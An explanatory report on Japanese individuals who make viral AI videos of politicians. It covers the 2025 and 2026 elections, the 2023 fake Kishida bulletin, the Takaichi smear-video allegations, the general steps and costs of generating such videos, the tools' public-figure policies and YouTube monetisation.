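# Japanese creators of viral AI videos of politicians since the 2025 upper house election

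## Why did AI videos of politicians take off in Japan in 2025 and 2026?

Since the summer of 2025, individuals in Japan have been using AI to make videos of politicians and posting them on YouTube, X and similar sites. Some of the videos get millions of views. Most of the makers present themselves as private creators with no role in a party or a broadcaster. The best-known, Hiroto Aoyama, began posting on YouTube in July 2025 and has shown Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin singing about peace.

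Two developments help explain why AI videos of politicians took off in Japan. Tools that turn a sentence of text into a video of a moving, talking figure reached the public in the spring of 2025. By that July, a large share of Japanese voters already followed politics through short videos that strangers had cut, titled and posted. Nobody has measured how much each development contributed, and the evidence for both is largely their timing.

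### Two elections in seven months

Japan's parliament, the Diet, has two chambers. The lower house, or House of Representatives, has 465 members and the decisive say in choosing the prime minister. The prime minister can dissolve the lower house and call an early election. The upper house, or House of Councillors, has 248 members with six-year terms. Voters choose half of them every three years, so upper house elections happen on a regular schedule.

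In the upper house election on 20 July 2025, the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the conservative party that has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955, and its partner Komeito won 47 seats. They had aimed for 50, and the shortfall cost them their majority, according to Sasada (笹田) in *変わるテレビの選挙報道*, a study of television's election coverage. They had already lost their majority in the lower house. The gains went to the Democratic Party for the People, which promised to raise take-home pay, and to Sanseito, a right-wing populist party with the slogan "Japanese First". Sanseito's leader, Sohei Kamiya, had held its only upper house seat since 2022. *Why a 'mini Trump' is breaking through in Japan* (Yamamoto, 2025) reported that 14 colleagues would join him. Kamiya, a former supermarket manager, had created the party on YouTube during the pandemic, according to Yeung (2025) in *How did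 a right-wing populist party that began on YouTube win big*.

Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba resigned in September. His successor, Sanae Takaichi, from the LDP's nationalist wing, lost Komeito as a partner and called a risky snap election after four months in office. She dissolved the lower house on 23 January 2026, leaving sixteen days until the vote, according to *Japan's AI Slop Battle Against Election Fake News*, from the training company AI CERTS. On 8 February the LDP won 316 of the 465 seats, the most any single party has won in postwar Japan, according to ANU Crawford School's *How Sana-mania swept Japan*. The main opposition, the Centrist Reform Alliance, which united Komeito and the Constitutional Democratic Party, fell to 49.

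### An audience already used to political video

A clip video, in Japanese *kirinuki*, is a short video that someone cuts from longer footage, such as a speech or a debate, and reposts. The political influence of clips became obvious in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo. Shinji Ishimaru, whose street speeches had spread online as clips, came second with 1,658,363 votes, about 375,000 more than the opposition politician Renho, according to Sasada. The established media had expected a contest between Renho and the incumbent, Yuriko Koike.

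A year later these clips, or "highlight videos", played a major role in the upper house race, The Japan Times reported. Some creators wanted to help a party or a candidate, while others wanted advertising revenue from views. One clip-maker, a former company employee in his thirties living in Tokyo, had started making clips in December 2023.

The political scientist Hiroshi Murakami (村上, 2025) cites an exit poll by the news agency Jiji Press in *2025年参議院選挙における政党の政治宣伝*, a Ritsumeikan University study of the parties' propaganda in the 2025 upper house election. In the poll, 46.9% of voters said they had consulted social media or video sites at least to some extent when choosing whom to vote for, and 50.0% said they had not, or not much. The two groups voted very differently in the proportional part of the election, where people vote for party lists.

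| Party | Consulted social media or video sites (%) | Did not, or not much (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sanseito | 23.9 | 7.5 |
| Democratic Party for the People | 16.5 | 9.7 |
| LDP | 11.5 | 28.5 |
| Reiwa Shinsengumi (left-wing populist) | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Constitutional Democratic Party | 7.0 | 17.4 |
| Japan Innovation Party | 5.9 | 8.1 |

Murakami concludes that the LDP and the Constitutional Democrats would have kept their lead over the newer parties if most voters had relied on sources other than social media. An exit poll is weak evidence for that, because people who already liked Sanseito had a reason to look for its videos. Murakami also concedes in a footnote that the voters who ignored social media were probably older, which would affect their choice of party anyway. The estimate of the online audience, close to half of those who voted, is much more reliable.

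Sanseito rose quickly, from 3.3% of the proportional vote in the 2022 upper house election to 12.6% in 2025. Polls a month before the 2025 vote still had it at around 5%. Turnout also rose between the two elections, from about 52% to about 58.5%. Murakami suspects that online campaigning brought in people who had never cared much about politics, and cites a television report in which 13 of 15 supporters at Sanseito rallies described themselves that way. Fifteen people at rallies are a small sample, but the idea deserves a proper survey.

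The parties' reach on YouTube did not match their size. Kolr's *大きく後退した自民党と勢いを増す参政党と国民民主党のYouTube状況* (2025) reports that on 20 July 2025 the LDP had more followers than Sanseito or the Democratic Party for the People on X and Facebook, but both parties were far ahead of it on YouTube. Sanseito's main campaign video showed about 20 million views by August. The Constitutional Democrats' main offering at that point was a very long video titled "press conference", in which Murakami found an intelligent exchange with reporters. Sanseito also worked harder to steer people online, putting QR codes in three places on its page of the official election bulletin, while the LDP's page had none.

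Parties made only part of this material. Murakami repeats a claim, without giving figures, that clips of Sanseito drew far more views than the party's own videos. Murakami's impression is that boastful or aggressive titles did well, such as those announcing that a politician had demolished an opponent or hit back at a rude reporter. YouTube helps such videos spread because, after a viewer watches one political video, it recommends many more like it. It also reportedly gives videos with high view counts better placement, though the company does not publish the details. Since views can earn money, clip-makers have a reason to pick the parties that already attract attention.

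YouTube search results seem to be more lopsided in some elections than in others. Before the Hyogo governor's election of 2024, Murakami searched YouTube for the name of the election. More than half of the first 30 results favoured the incumbent, Motohiko Saito, and none came from the rival camps. A similar search on the eve and the day of the 2025 vote brought up plenty on Sanseito and the Democratic Party for the People, but also other parties and many television reports. These are one person's searches, but research on the 2024 elections from Keio University (2025) is consistent with them. Videos from traditional media held some share of YouTube viewing in that year's lower house election and a smaller share in Hyogo, and users tended to stay with channels that matched their interests.

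Short-video feeds such as YouTube Shorts and TikTok made it even easier for outsiders to break in. An algorithm picks each video, often from someone the viewer has never heard of, so a newcomer with no subscribers can reach a large audience with a single striking video. Clip-makers had shown that this worked for politics before AI video was any good. AI creators probably followed their example, though it is unclear how many had made clips themselves.

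### What changed in the tools

Generative AI video is moving images, often with sound, that a model produces from a text prompt, a photograph or existing footage. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media that realistically shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. The two categories only partly overlap. A video of an invented grandmother complaining about taxes is generative AI video but not a deepfake, because she is not a real person. Deepfakes can also be audio only, such as a clip of a real candidate's cloned voice. Both terms cover jokes as well as attempts to deceive.

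Deepfakes of Japanese politicians predate the present wave. In November 2023, a fake video of Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, spread on X. It showed him making explicit sexual remarks in what looked like a live news broadcast, with Nippon Television's logo and a "Breaking News" ticker. The creator, a man in his twenties, told reporters that it had taken about an hour and was a "little joke", according to The Japan Times (2023). He had trained an AI on Kishida's voice from press conferences and party speeches, and had also used AI for the mouth movements. The full version, nearly four minutes long, had been on the video site Niconico since the summer. A 30-second cut on X then passed 2.32 million views within a day, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Prime Minister Kishida Also Targeted by AI Deepfake... Spreading on SNS*. One person could already make a political deepfake that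 drew millions of views, but could not easily invent a whole scene.

Making AI videos of politicians speaking or singing became practical in 2025. Earlier video generators mostly produced silent clips, so creators had to make the voice separately and then fit the lips to it. Google announced Veo 3 on 20 May 2025, two months before the upper house vote. It could turn a short written prompt into a clip of about eight seconds, with realistic motion and matching speech, sound effects and background noise. OpenAI's Sora 2, which also generates sound with the picture, followed on 30 September, between the two elections.

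The tools have kept improving. Kling 4.0, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, can generate up to 30 seconds of video at a time and combine up to 15 reference images, videos and subjects, according to Kling AI's *AI-generated japan ideas*. One photograph and ten seconds of recorded voice are now enough to make a convincing lookalike, according to a television programme covered in J-CAST ニュース's *AIニセ動画が横行、たけしさんの「なりすまし人生相談」も拡散...「知らないやつからお礼を言われた」* (2026).

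### AI material in the July 2025 campaign

The first complaints came before the votes were counted. An upper house member from the Constitutional Democratic Party who was running for re-election protested on social media about a YouTube video in which an AI-generated voice resembling the candidate's said things the candidate had never said. The Jiji Press report carried in The Nation Thailand's *2025 POLLS* (2025) gives only the candidate's side and does not include a view count or identify who made the video.

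The same report describes another false video from that campaign, which claimed that Ishiba had threatened a newscaster during a commercial break. The Japan Fact-Check Centre, a nonprofit, judged the claim false and traced the video to edited footage. The July 2025 video relied on ordinary cutting and a misleading caption, so AI does not account for every fake that summer.

Claims of foreign interference need similar care. Foreign actors reportedly used generative AI and bot farms to spread misinformation during the campaign, according to the OECD's *AI-Driven Foreign Election Interference Prompts Japanese Government Response* (2025). But that entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents is an AI-written summary, and the database's assessment found no realised harm in the news article behind it. A cybersecurity company, Japan Nexus Intelligence, did detect about 9,400 social media accounts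 that behaved like bots, for instance by reposting in bulk. Of the 170 it examined closely, 77 had spread particular assertions heavily in July. Its head analyst would not say whether anyone had interfered, according to Asia News Network's *Certain claims spread rapidly on social media during Japan's Upper House election* (2026). Bots of this kind amplify posts regardless of who wrote them, so they reveal little about people who make videos under their own name or channel.

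By the July 2025 election, viewers had begun to recognise AI videos of real people. AI likenesses were already common outside politics. According to Japan Today's *43,000 non-consensual AI celebrity deepfakes created in 2 months*, a nonprofit that protects performers' rights counted over 43,000 images and videos in about two months from June 2025 that it suspected of copying the faces or voices of Japanese celebrities and voice actors without consent. Abroad, politicians were posting AI videos themselves. In the week of the Japanese vote, Trump shared one of Barack Obama being arrested, which DW's *Fact check* (2025) called clearly fake.

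### The short campaign of February 2026

By the next election the LDP had caught up online. A video message from Takaichi on the party's YouTube channel passed 100 million views in ten days. ANU Crawford School noted that this raised questions about how much the party had paid to promote it. Takaichi's posts on X averaged 5,200 reposts, while the average for Sanseito's Kamiya fell from 3,100 to 1,600. Election videos on YouTube drew roughly 2.8 billion views, about ten times as many as in the 2024 lower house campaign, according to Financial News' *YouTube Shorts Shook Up Japan's Election* (2026).

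A campaign this short probably suited AI creators, because someone who can make a video in an hour or an evening can respond to news the day it breaks, and fact-checkers and opponents have little time to reply. The Star's *Japan election* (2026) reports that one altered version of a Centrist Reform Alliance campaign broadcast, in which AI made the party's two leaders, Yoshihiko Noda and Tetsuo Saito, dance together, had more than 1.6 million views on X six days before the vote.

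The line between private creators and parties also came into dispute in this campaign. The magazine *Weekly Bunshun* alleged that people with links to Takaichi's campaign had circulated videos disparaging rival candidates. Takaichi's camp denied it, and the prime minister said that neither she nor her secretaries had any prior relationship with the man accused of producing them, as News On Japan's *Controversy Erupts Over Prime Minister Takaichi's Alleged Smear Video* reported in June 2026. Parliament passed election rules on AI labels in July, after allegations of AI-made smears in this election and in the LDP's 2025 leadership race, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Japan tightens social media rules for elections* (2026).

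## Who makes these videos, and what do they show?

Hiroto Aoyama began posting after the online excitement around the July 2025 election, but his video of Trump and Putin singing about peace has little to do with Japanese party politics. It could be a joke at the two leaders' expense or a sincere wish for peace. There is little reliable information on how many people watch his videos, whether he labels them as AI, or what he says about his work.

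Unlike most of these creators, Aoyama is known by name. Creators willing to be identified probably make different videos from those who stay anonymous, so his videos are a poor guide to what the others make.

### The man behind the fake Kishida bulletin

The man who made the fake news bulletin of Prime Minister Kishida in 2023 has given the fullest account of any maker. In the video, Kishida wears a suit and speaks straight to the camera. The caption reads "Prime Minister Kishida: I definitely did it", in a font close to the one Nippon Television uses, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Fake video triggers fears of AI spreading misinformation*. The word "LIVE" also appears on screen.

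The video's maker, a 25-year-old man living in Osaka, told the Yomiuri that he had made it for fun, Asia Business Daily reported. He had also made videos of Shinzo Abe, the former prime minister. The Japan Times quoted him as saying, "I didn't think it would create such a stir."

The video's history fits its creator's claim that it was a joke fairly well, though he had an obvious reason to say so while facing a national row. The original had been on Niconico for months before it caused any stir. The site has a long tradition of absurd remixes of public figures, and its regular users would probably have recognised the genre. On X, many people would have come across the shortened version among real news.

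Nippon Television called the abuse of its programme logo "totally unforgivable" and said it would take action, according to Khaosod English's *Fake video of Japan PM making sexual remarks goes viral* (2023). Experts told the Yomiuri that the video was a malicious manipulation. The experts and the maker could both be right, since the experts were judging how the video looked to viewers and the maker was describing what he had meant by it.

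### Dancing leaders and a red logo

Much less is known about who made the videos in the February 2026 campaign. The video of the Centrist Reform Alliance's leaders, Noda and Saito, dancing was an altered campaign broadcast, a formal statement that parties record for television during an election.

An anonymous account uploaded the video on 30 January, according to a blog post by the company AI CERTS, but no better source supports the date or the account. If the date is right, the video got its 1.6 million views on X in about three days. The Star does not identify the maker or mention an AI label.

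The video made two party leaders look silly in the middle of a campaign, but viewers can't tell from the video alone why it was made. Its creator may have opposed the leaders, found the idea of two veteran politicians dancing funny, or wanted more followers.

Another fake from the campaign showed two party leaders beside a red, communist-style logo, according to The Decoder's *Japan's lower house election becomes a testing ground for generative AI misinformation*. This may be a version of the same altered broadcast, since the Centrist Reform Alliance had two leaders who appeared together. But The Decoder does not name the politicians, who could just as well be the heads of two different parties. It also does not say who made the fake, where it was posted or how many views it got.

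The logo suggests a political point, because calling an opponent a communist is an old line of attack in Japan, as elsewhere. A dance implies no similar accusation. If the two clips come from the same video, there is a stronger case that it is political mockery.

### Grandmothers and passers-by who do not exist

Some of the most-watched material showed no politicians. The Decoder describes a YouTube channel on which AI-generated grandmothers ranted about politics. It had drawn nearly six million views by the February election. That total covers the whole channel, so no single video on it necessarily did better than the videos of dancing leaders. A regular viewer could also account for dozens of the views.

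A creator who invents a grandmother needs no photograph or voice sample of a real person, and nobody can complain of being misquoted. Once the character works, the creator can give her a new grievance every day. A channel like this could easily become AI slop, meaning low-effort AI-made content produced in quantity to attract views. Whether this one did depends on how much work went into each video, which is not known. It is also not known who ran the channel or whether the videos carried a label.

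The rants were about politics, so it is reasonable to guess that they were meant as political comment. But someone who only wanted views might also choose that subject during an election.

During the same campaign, fake street interviews and images made with generative AI showed invented members of the public backing a particular candidate. They spread widely on social media, and fact-checking organisations warned voters about them, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Political Videos Spread During Japanese Election* (2026). These fakes are more troubling than a grandmother character giving her opinion on a comedy channel, because they appear to show what ordinary voters think and can make a candidate look more popular than they are.

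The OECD entry puts the audience in the millions, but it is another machine-written summary and doesn't give view counts for individual videos or name the candidate or the maker. The candidate's supporters are the most obvious possibility because they had the most to gain. But as with the 2025 clips, the maker might have been someone who wanted views and picked a candidate who was already popular.

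### Accusations about who is responsible

When creators don't explain why they made a video, its targets often suggest a motive. Jun Azumi, a veteran opposition politician and former finance minister, was the subject of an altered clip and blamed creators who earn money from views. He may well be right, but the clip harmed him, and his explanation doesn't come from whoever made it.

Money is a plausible motive. According to the summary in Business & Human Rights Centre's *Japan* (2026), a Japan Times article from the day before the February vote linked the surge in misleading content partly to the chance for anyone to earn quick money. But the clip-makers who wanted advertising revenue in 2025 were cutting up real footage, and none of the makers of the AI videos described here has publicly given money as the reason.

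The *Weekly Bunshun* allegations about videos disparaging Takaichi's rivals suggest organised campaigning rather than private creators acting alone. News On Japan reported in June that after her camp denied the allegations in May, the magazine said audio recordings existed, and opposition parties stepped up their questioning in the Diet.

In July one of Takaichi's secretaries denied in a written statement that he had created the videos. He also said he could not confirm whether a recording the magazine had published came from the online meeting in question, or whether he had been in contact with the accused man before the election, according to Jiji Press' *PM Takaichi’s Secretary Denies Creating Defamatory Videos* (2026). This is weaker than the prime minister's earlier denial that her secretaries had any prior relationship with the man, but it is not an admission and does not show who made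 the videos. Junya Ogawa, who by then led the Centrist Reform Alliance, said the scandal was far from over and called for the secretary to face questions in the Diet.

The table sorts the makers by purpose. Only the Kishida entry rests on a maker's own explanation.

| Likely purpose | Maker or video | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | Fake Kishida bulletin, 2023 | The maker called it a "little joke" and said he made it for fun |
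| Entertainment or political comment | Hiroto Aoyama's videos | Inferred from the song about peace and from when he started |
| Political comment, possibly income | AI grandmothers channel | Inferred from the subject of the rants |
| Political comment | Two leaders with a red logo | Inferred from the communist imagery |
| Income | Altered clip of Jun Azumi | Azumi's accusation only |
| Unknown | Noda and Saito dancing | Anonymous account, no known statement |
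| Unknown | Fake street interviews | They favoured one candidate, but the maker is unidentified |
| Unknown | Videos disparaging Takaichi's rivals | *Weekly Bunshun* alleges campaign links, which Takaichi's camp denies |

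## How is such a video made, and can anyone now do it?

Creators have some basis for claiming that anyone can now make a fake. The man behind the Kishida bulletin made it in about an hour in 2023, with much worse tools than today's. Two days before the February 2026 election, a newspaper editorial carried in QOSHE's *Social Media and Disinformation* (2026) reported a widespread belief that generative AI was making it easier for anyone to create fake videos. It has clearly become easier, but whether anyone can do it depends on whether the video only has to be recognisable, or also has to look real or find an audience.

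### From idea to upload

The maker of the Kishida video altered existing footage. The Yomiuri Shimbun reported that he took a clip from a news report on an online press conference, recorded the vulgar lines himself, and used a voice changer to sound like the prime minister. He then adjusted Kishida's mouth to match the words and added the caption.

A creator who wants to show Trump and Putin singing together has no footage of it, so the whole scene has to be produced. The work usually starts with an idea and a script. A chatbot can draft lyrics or dialogue in seconds, but the creator still has to judge whether the joke is funny and whether people will care about it this week. The creator then breaks the script into shots, deciding what each one shows and how long it lasts.

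The next step is a reference image, a still picture that fixes what a character looks like. Without one, a video model generates the person anew for each clip, and the singer's face or tie may change between shots. Some models accept more than pictures. According to RCTV's *AI video landscape 2026* (2026), ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 takes text, images, video and audio in a single prompt and is good at keeping a character consistent.

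The model then generates the shots. Most leading video models use a method called diffusion. The model starts with random noise, like the static on an old television, and removes it step by step until what remains is a video that fits the prompt. To reduce the computing needed, it works on a version of the video that is heavily compressed in height, width and time. Because every attempt starts from different noise, the same prompt gives noticeably different results each time, as Activant Capital's *Is video AI having its GPT-3 moment* explains. One attempt may be excellent, while the next may give the singer a sixth finger. The creator's main job at this stage is to pick the best result, and to know how to change the prompt when none is good enough.

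Newer video models produce speech and sound along with the picture, which suits a short spoken joke. A song is harder because it has to continue across many clips, and clips generated separately would each have different music. A creator would normally make the song first, and music models such as Google's Lyria 3 can generate one from a written description. Copying a particular person's voice takes a different kind of model, which learns from recordings of that person.

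The lips then have to match the song. A video model that accepts audio may do this itself, or a separate tool can redraw the mouth frame by frame. Small errors are easy to see because people are used to watching speakers' mouths.

Editing still depends heavily on the creator, who picks the best clips, trims them, puts them in order and cuts to the beat. Models are taking over some of this work. Seedance 2.0 can put several camera shots, with cuts between them, into one clip, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Captions help people who watch with the sound off, and can also change what a video appears to be, as the "Breaking News" banner did for the Kishida fake. Finally, the creator uploads the file with a title, a thumbnail and, where the platform requires it, an AI label.

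### What a one-minute song costs

Google's Veo 3.1 makes clips of up to eight seconds and Kling 3.0 makes clips of up to ten, according to WaveSpeed's *Best AI Video Generator 2026* (2026). Music videos cut quickly and clips often go wrong near the end, so a creator might use only five seconds of each. At that length, a one-minute video of two leaders singing needs 12 shots.

If the creator also makes four attempts at each shot and keeps one, they generate 48 eight-second clips, or 384 seconds of video. They throw away 36 clips and trim the other 12, so about five-sixths of the footage goes unused.

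The figure of four attempts is a guess, and there is little good data on it. WaveSpeed's model comparison ran each prompt only three times, and its author warned readers to treat the success rates as personal observations.

The next table shows what those 384 seconds would cost at rates published by about May 2026. Developers pay these rates to use a model through its API, the interface that lets one program call another. Many private creators probably pay for a monthly subscription instead, so their costs would differ.

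| Model | Price per second | Cost of 384 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | $0.40 | $153.60 |
| Seedance 2.0 | $0.30 | $115.20 |
| Seedance 2.0 Fast | $0.24 | $92.16 |
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | $0.07 | $26.88 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite, lower resolution | $0.05 | $19.20 |

The Grok Imagine rate is based on the $4.20 per minute given in *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, also from DeepLearning.AI, and the Lite rate comes from RCTV. The Veo 3.1 price is the least certain. In *The documentation for Veo 3.1 using table is incostient*, a post on Google's forum, a developer complained that one Google page listed $0.40 per video while the documentation gave $0.40 per second. The per-second price is more likely, because Google had set that rate for the previous version. If the other page were right, the 48 clips would cost only $19.20.

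Prices have fallen quickly. Google had earlier cut the price of Veo 3 from $0.75 to $0.40 per second, according to Neowin's *Google Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast models get a price cut*. At the old rate, the same footage would have cost $288. Creators can also save money by drafting on a cheap model and making the final version on a better one, as The Rogue Marketing's *Google Veo Lyria video music generation API pricing May 2026* (2026) recommends. If the 36 rejected clips came from Veo 3.1 Lite and the 12 final ones from the standard model, the total would be $52.80. It would probably be higher, since the better model starts from new noise and may not reproduce a draft the creator liked.

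The creator's time is likely to matter more than the money. The figures below are all assumptions, for someone who already knows the tools.

| Task | Assumed minutes |
|---|---|
| Idea, lyrics and list of shots | 30 |
| Reference images | 20 |
| Song and voices | 30 |
| 48 attempts at 3 minutes each | 144 |
| Editing and lip corrections | 60 |
| Captions, title, thumbnail and upload | 15 |
| Total | 299 |

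The total is about five hours, though this depends mostly on the number of attempts per shot. With two attempts, the work takes under four hours and the footage costs half as much. With eight, it takes more than seven hours and the Veo 3.1 bill passes $300. A beginner would need longer, and the estimate excludes time lost when a tool blocks a request to show a real politician.

WaveSpeed lists a maximum clip length of 25 seconds for OpenAI's Sora 2, a model then nearing its shutdown, so three clips could in theory have covered the song. But using fewer clips would not necessarily reduce waste by much, because a distorted face in the twentieth second of one clip would spoil about a third of the video.

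### One hour, four hours and 200 videos a day

The Kishida fake reportedly took about an hour to make in 2023. A film-like video made from one photograph in February 2026 reportedly took about four hours, even though the tools had improved enormously by then.

The two figures are for different jobs. In 2023 the maker changed the voice and mouth in existing TV footage. A creator who starts from one photograph has to generate everything else, including the movement, the setting and each change of camera angle. Creators have used better tools partly to attempt more ambitious videos, so the time per video has not necessarily dropped.

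The full Kishida video lasted 3 minutes and 43 seconds, according to The Asia Business Daily. If the hour covered all of it, the man spent only about 16 minutes on each finished minute. It is unclear whether the hour included collecting recordings and preparing the voice, or only the final assembly. His estimate may also be inaccurate, since creators may round the time down when they describe a video as a "little joke" or up when they want credit for their craft.

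A far more extreme figure comes from the dispute over videos attacking Takaichi's rivals. Ken Matsui, the entrepreneur who says he produced them, told *Weekly Bunshun* that he generated 100 to 200 AI videos a day during the 2025 LDP leadership race, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Even if he worked around the clock, he would have had to finish a video every 7 to 14 minutes. *Weekly Bunshun* described the process as "almost completely automated", according to *Dirty tricks* (2026), an article in the magazine of the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan. If the number is accurate, the videos must have been short, simple or built from templates, because nobody could make 200 carefully edited musicals a day.

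Many people have questioned Matsui's reliability, and some argue that he acted on his own initiative to gain publicity or favour. But the claimed rate is technically plausible, whoever was behind the work.

### What the tools allow

A creator also needs a tool that allows videos of real politicians. In 2024, Google and OpenAI did not allow AI images or videos of public figures. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University found that the companies had loosened many of these limits by October 2025 (*Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too*, CJR, 2025).

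The Tow Center asked six image and video generators to show 15 politicians, technology leaders and other well-known people at a protest. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, allowed all 15, and Meta AI refused only the singer Taylor Swift. But both got the appearance of Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, wrong. Google's Gemini had been among the strictest until that month, when a new release began making realistic images of Joe Biden, Trump, Musk, Swift and the politician Andrew Cuomo.

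OpenAI had different policies for images and video. ChatGPT's image generator allowed images of about half the people tested, and public figures who objected had to fill in a form to opt out. Joanne Jang, who had led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, had argued that AI lab employees should not decide what people may create. Sora, the company's video app, was much stricter and showed people only if they had made a reusable likeness of themselves and let others use it. OpenAI attributed the difference to the added risk of deception from hyperrealistic video and sound. The detection company Reality Defender still produced deepfakes on Sora within a day of its release.

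OpenAI also restricted Sora videos of figures such as Michael Jackson and Martin Luther King Jr., but only after protests from family estates and an actors' union, according to OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026).

The Tow Center's test is a rough guide to what a Japanese creator could have done at the time. The published results name US public figures, and a tool might have handled requests for Takaichi or Noda differently. Much of the test also concerned still images. Gemini drew Trump at a protest, but that doesn't establish that Google's video model, Veo, would generate a video of him singing. A protest is also a fairly mild scene compared with a fake confession, which a tool might still have refused to make.

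The available tools have changed since then. OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026 and scheduled the Sora API to end on 24 September, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026*. ChatGPT's image generator was to stay, according to CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*. OpenAI thus closed the strictest product in the Tow Center's test and kept its more permissive one. It attributed the closure to its priorities for computing power, so the decision may not reflect a change in its views on depicting public figures.

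ByteDance tightened its restrictions, at least in its own editing app, CapCut. There, the Seedance 2.0 model blocks input images that contain real faces, whether a prime minister's or the creator's own, and adds an invisible watermark to its output.

Company policies are harder to enforce on open models, which anyone can download. LTX-2.3, for example, runs on a home computer with a good graphics card, according to RCTV's *AI video stack 2026* (2026). No company checks each request when someone runs a model at home, though the law still applies to what they post.

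### Recognisable, convincing, popular

Almost anyone with a phone or computer can now make a short AI video of a recognisable person, if the tool allows that person's likeness. RCTV lists a free generator inside YouTube Shorts and the YouTube Create app, and Grok Imagine comes at no extra charge with X's Basic and Premium subscriptions. The 43,000 suspected copies of Japanese performers counted in 2025 suggest that making likenesses was already common. That count doesn't measure how many people made them, so a few accounts could have made a large share.

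Free access limits anyone making a longer video. RCTV puts the free allowance for Veo 3.1 at ten clips a month, so the 48 attempts in the example above would take five months.

Making a convincing video is harder. In February 2026 a fake circulated in the Philippines in which opposition leaders promised in unison to save the country. The lips did not match the sound, the voices were nothing like the real ones, and some faces and bodies were distorted, according to VERA Files' *Video of opposition saying they'll 'save PH' is made with AI* (2026). Showing several people speaking together probably made the result worse, because the model had more faces and voices to get right. The video's maker could have used the same generation of tools as everyone else.

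A much more realistic fake appeared in the United States soon afterwards. It showed James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, apparently speaking straight to the camera in front of a Texas flag. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee made the video, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). Such a committee can pay professionals and reject many bad versions. The comparison involves only two videos, but it fits the idea that skill and patience still matter.

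The choice of model also matters. Artificial Analysis ranks video models by showing people two results without naming the models and asking which they prefer. In mid-2026, Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse-1.0 shared the lead on its *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* with a score of 1211, while the best open model, a version of LTX-2.3, had 976. Under the usual formula for such scores, viewers would prefer either leader to the LTX-2.3 version about four times in five. By August, Google's Gemini Omni Flash had moved ahead with 1245, according to invideo's *Best AI Video Model in August 2026* (2026). These scores measure which videos people prefer, which may not be the ones that look most real.

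Some ordinary details are still hard enough for video models to be used as tests. *AI video supertest*, by dantaylorwatt, asked 15 leading models to show a delivery scooter stopping at a red light in Bath, with accurate lettering and a particular camera movement. A politician facing the camera at a lectern is a much easier subject. The earlier claim that one photograph and ten seconds of speech are enough for a convincing lookalike is therefore believable for a talking head, but less so for a minute of dancing, singing and changing camera angles. A patient amateur can probably produce a few convincing seconds of that kind of footage, but a convincing minute still takes practice.

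Getting a video to spread is the hardest part, and better generators do little to help. FCCJ reports, using figures from the election site go2senkyo.com, that about 90,000 videos shared the February 2026 campaign's 2.8 billion YouTube views, an average of about 31,000 each. Some videos had millions of views, so the typical one must have had far fewer than the average. The figures cover all kinds of election video, and AI videos may have done better or worse.

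Creators also face more competition for viewers, because production is cheap and more people are learning the tools. An AI film festival in Tokyo attracted more than 730 entries from over 60 countries and regions in only its second year, according to News On Japan's *AI Film Festival Japan Draws 730 Entries From More Than 60 Countries*.

A famous subject helps a video spread. The Kishida video's maker told the Yomiuri that videos of prime ministers "quickly get attention" because everyone knows them. Where and how a video appears also matters. The Kishida fake spread widely only after a short cut of it reached X. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of channels that drew those views with AI-made news presenters and content about the war in Ukraine. One of its videos falsely reported the destruction of a Ukrainian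 port under a catchy title and a bright thumbnail. The network got its views through a coordinated operation with many channels, which a person posting a first video doesn't have.

A video doesn't have to look real to spread. The Dor Brothers, a small studio that makes its videos entirely with AI, passed 16 million YouTube views with a rap video in which Trump smokes in a limousine. Nobody would mistake the scene for reality, according to The Star's *How a video studio embraced AI and stormed the Internet* (2025). But the makers were independent filmmakers, so the video is better evidence for the value of a good idea and skilled editing than for what a beginner can do.

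## What do the creators gain?

A creator might gain money, an audience, political influence or amusement from an AI video of a politician. Very few have said which they wanted. The man behind the fake Kishida bulletin said he made it for fun. According to a disputed account in *Weekly Bunshun*, Ken Matsui made his videos to help Takaichi beat her rivals. Nobody has published what any of these videos earned, so the evidence on money comes from YouTube's payment rules and from people who make other kinds of political video.

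### The audience

About 90,000 election videos drew 2.8 billion views on YouTube in the February 2026 campaign, roughly ten times the 2024 total. Videos about Takaichi drew about 450 million of those views, or 16%. The Asahi Shimbun, a national newspaper, published the figures on 23 February, according to Financial News. FCCJ credits them to the election site go2senkyo.com, so the Asahi probably used the site's data.

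The figures cover all election videos, and there is no separate count for AI ones. The two most-watched videos about Takaichi sound like real footage. In one, a Short with more than 5.8 million views, a supporter pulled her hand hard at a handshake event, and Takaichi then smiled and raised her taped hand. The other showed her chatting in a television studio with Hirofumi Yoshimura, the leader of the Japan Innovation Party.

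View counts can also reflect advertising. Takaichi's campaign message reached 100 million views in less than a third of the time the hit song "Idol" took. Promotion on X and other social media probably explains part of the surge, according to Jiji Press' *2026 POLLS* (2026).

Anyone looking for viewers could still see which subjects were popular. YouTube interest in Takaichi when she took office in October 2025 was triple the summer peak for Sanseito, according to an analysis by the same election site, reported in the Taipei Times (2026). The Asahi classed about half of the 100 most-viewed Takaichi videos as positive, and 80% of the top videos about the Centrist Reform Alliance as negative. A sincere admirer of Takaichi and someone who only wanted views could therefore have made much the same videos.

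### How YouTube pays

Monetisation is a platform's payment to a creator, usually a share of advertising revenue. To get that share on YouTube, a channel needs 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year, not counting Shorts, or 10 million Shorts views in the past 90 days, according to YouTube. In some countries a channel can start earning with 500 subscribers, but only from fan payments and shopping features.

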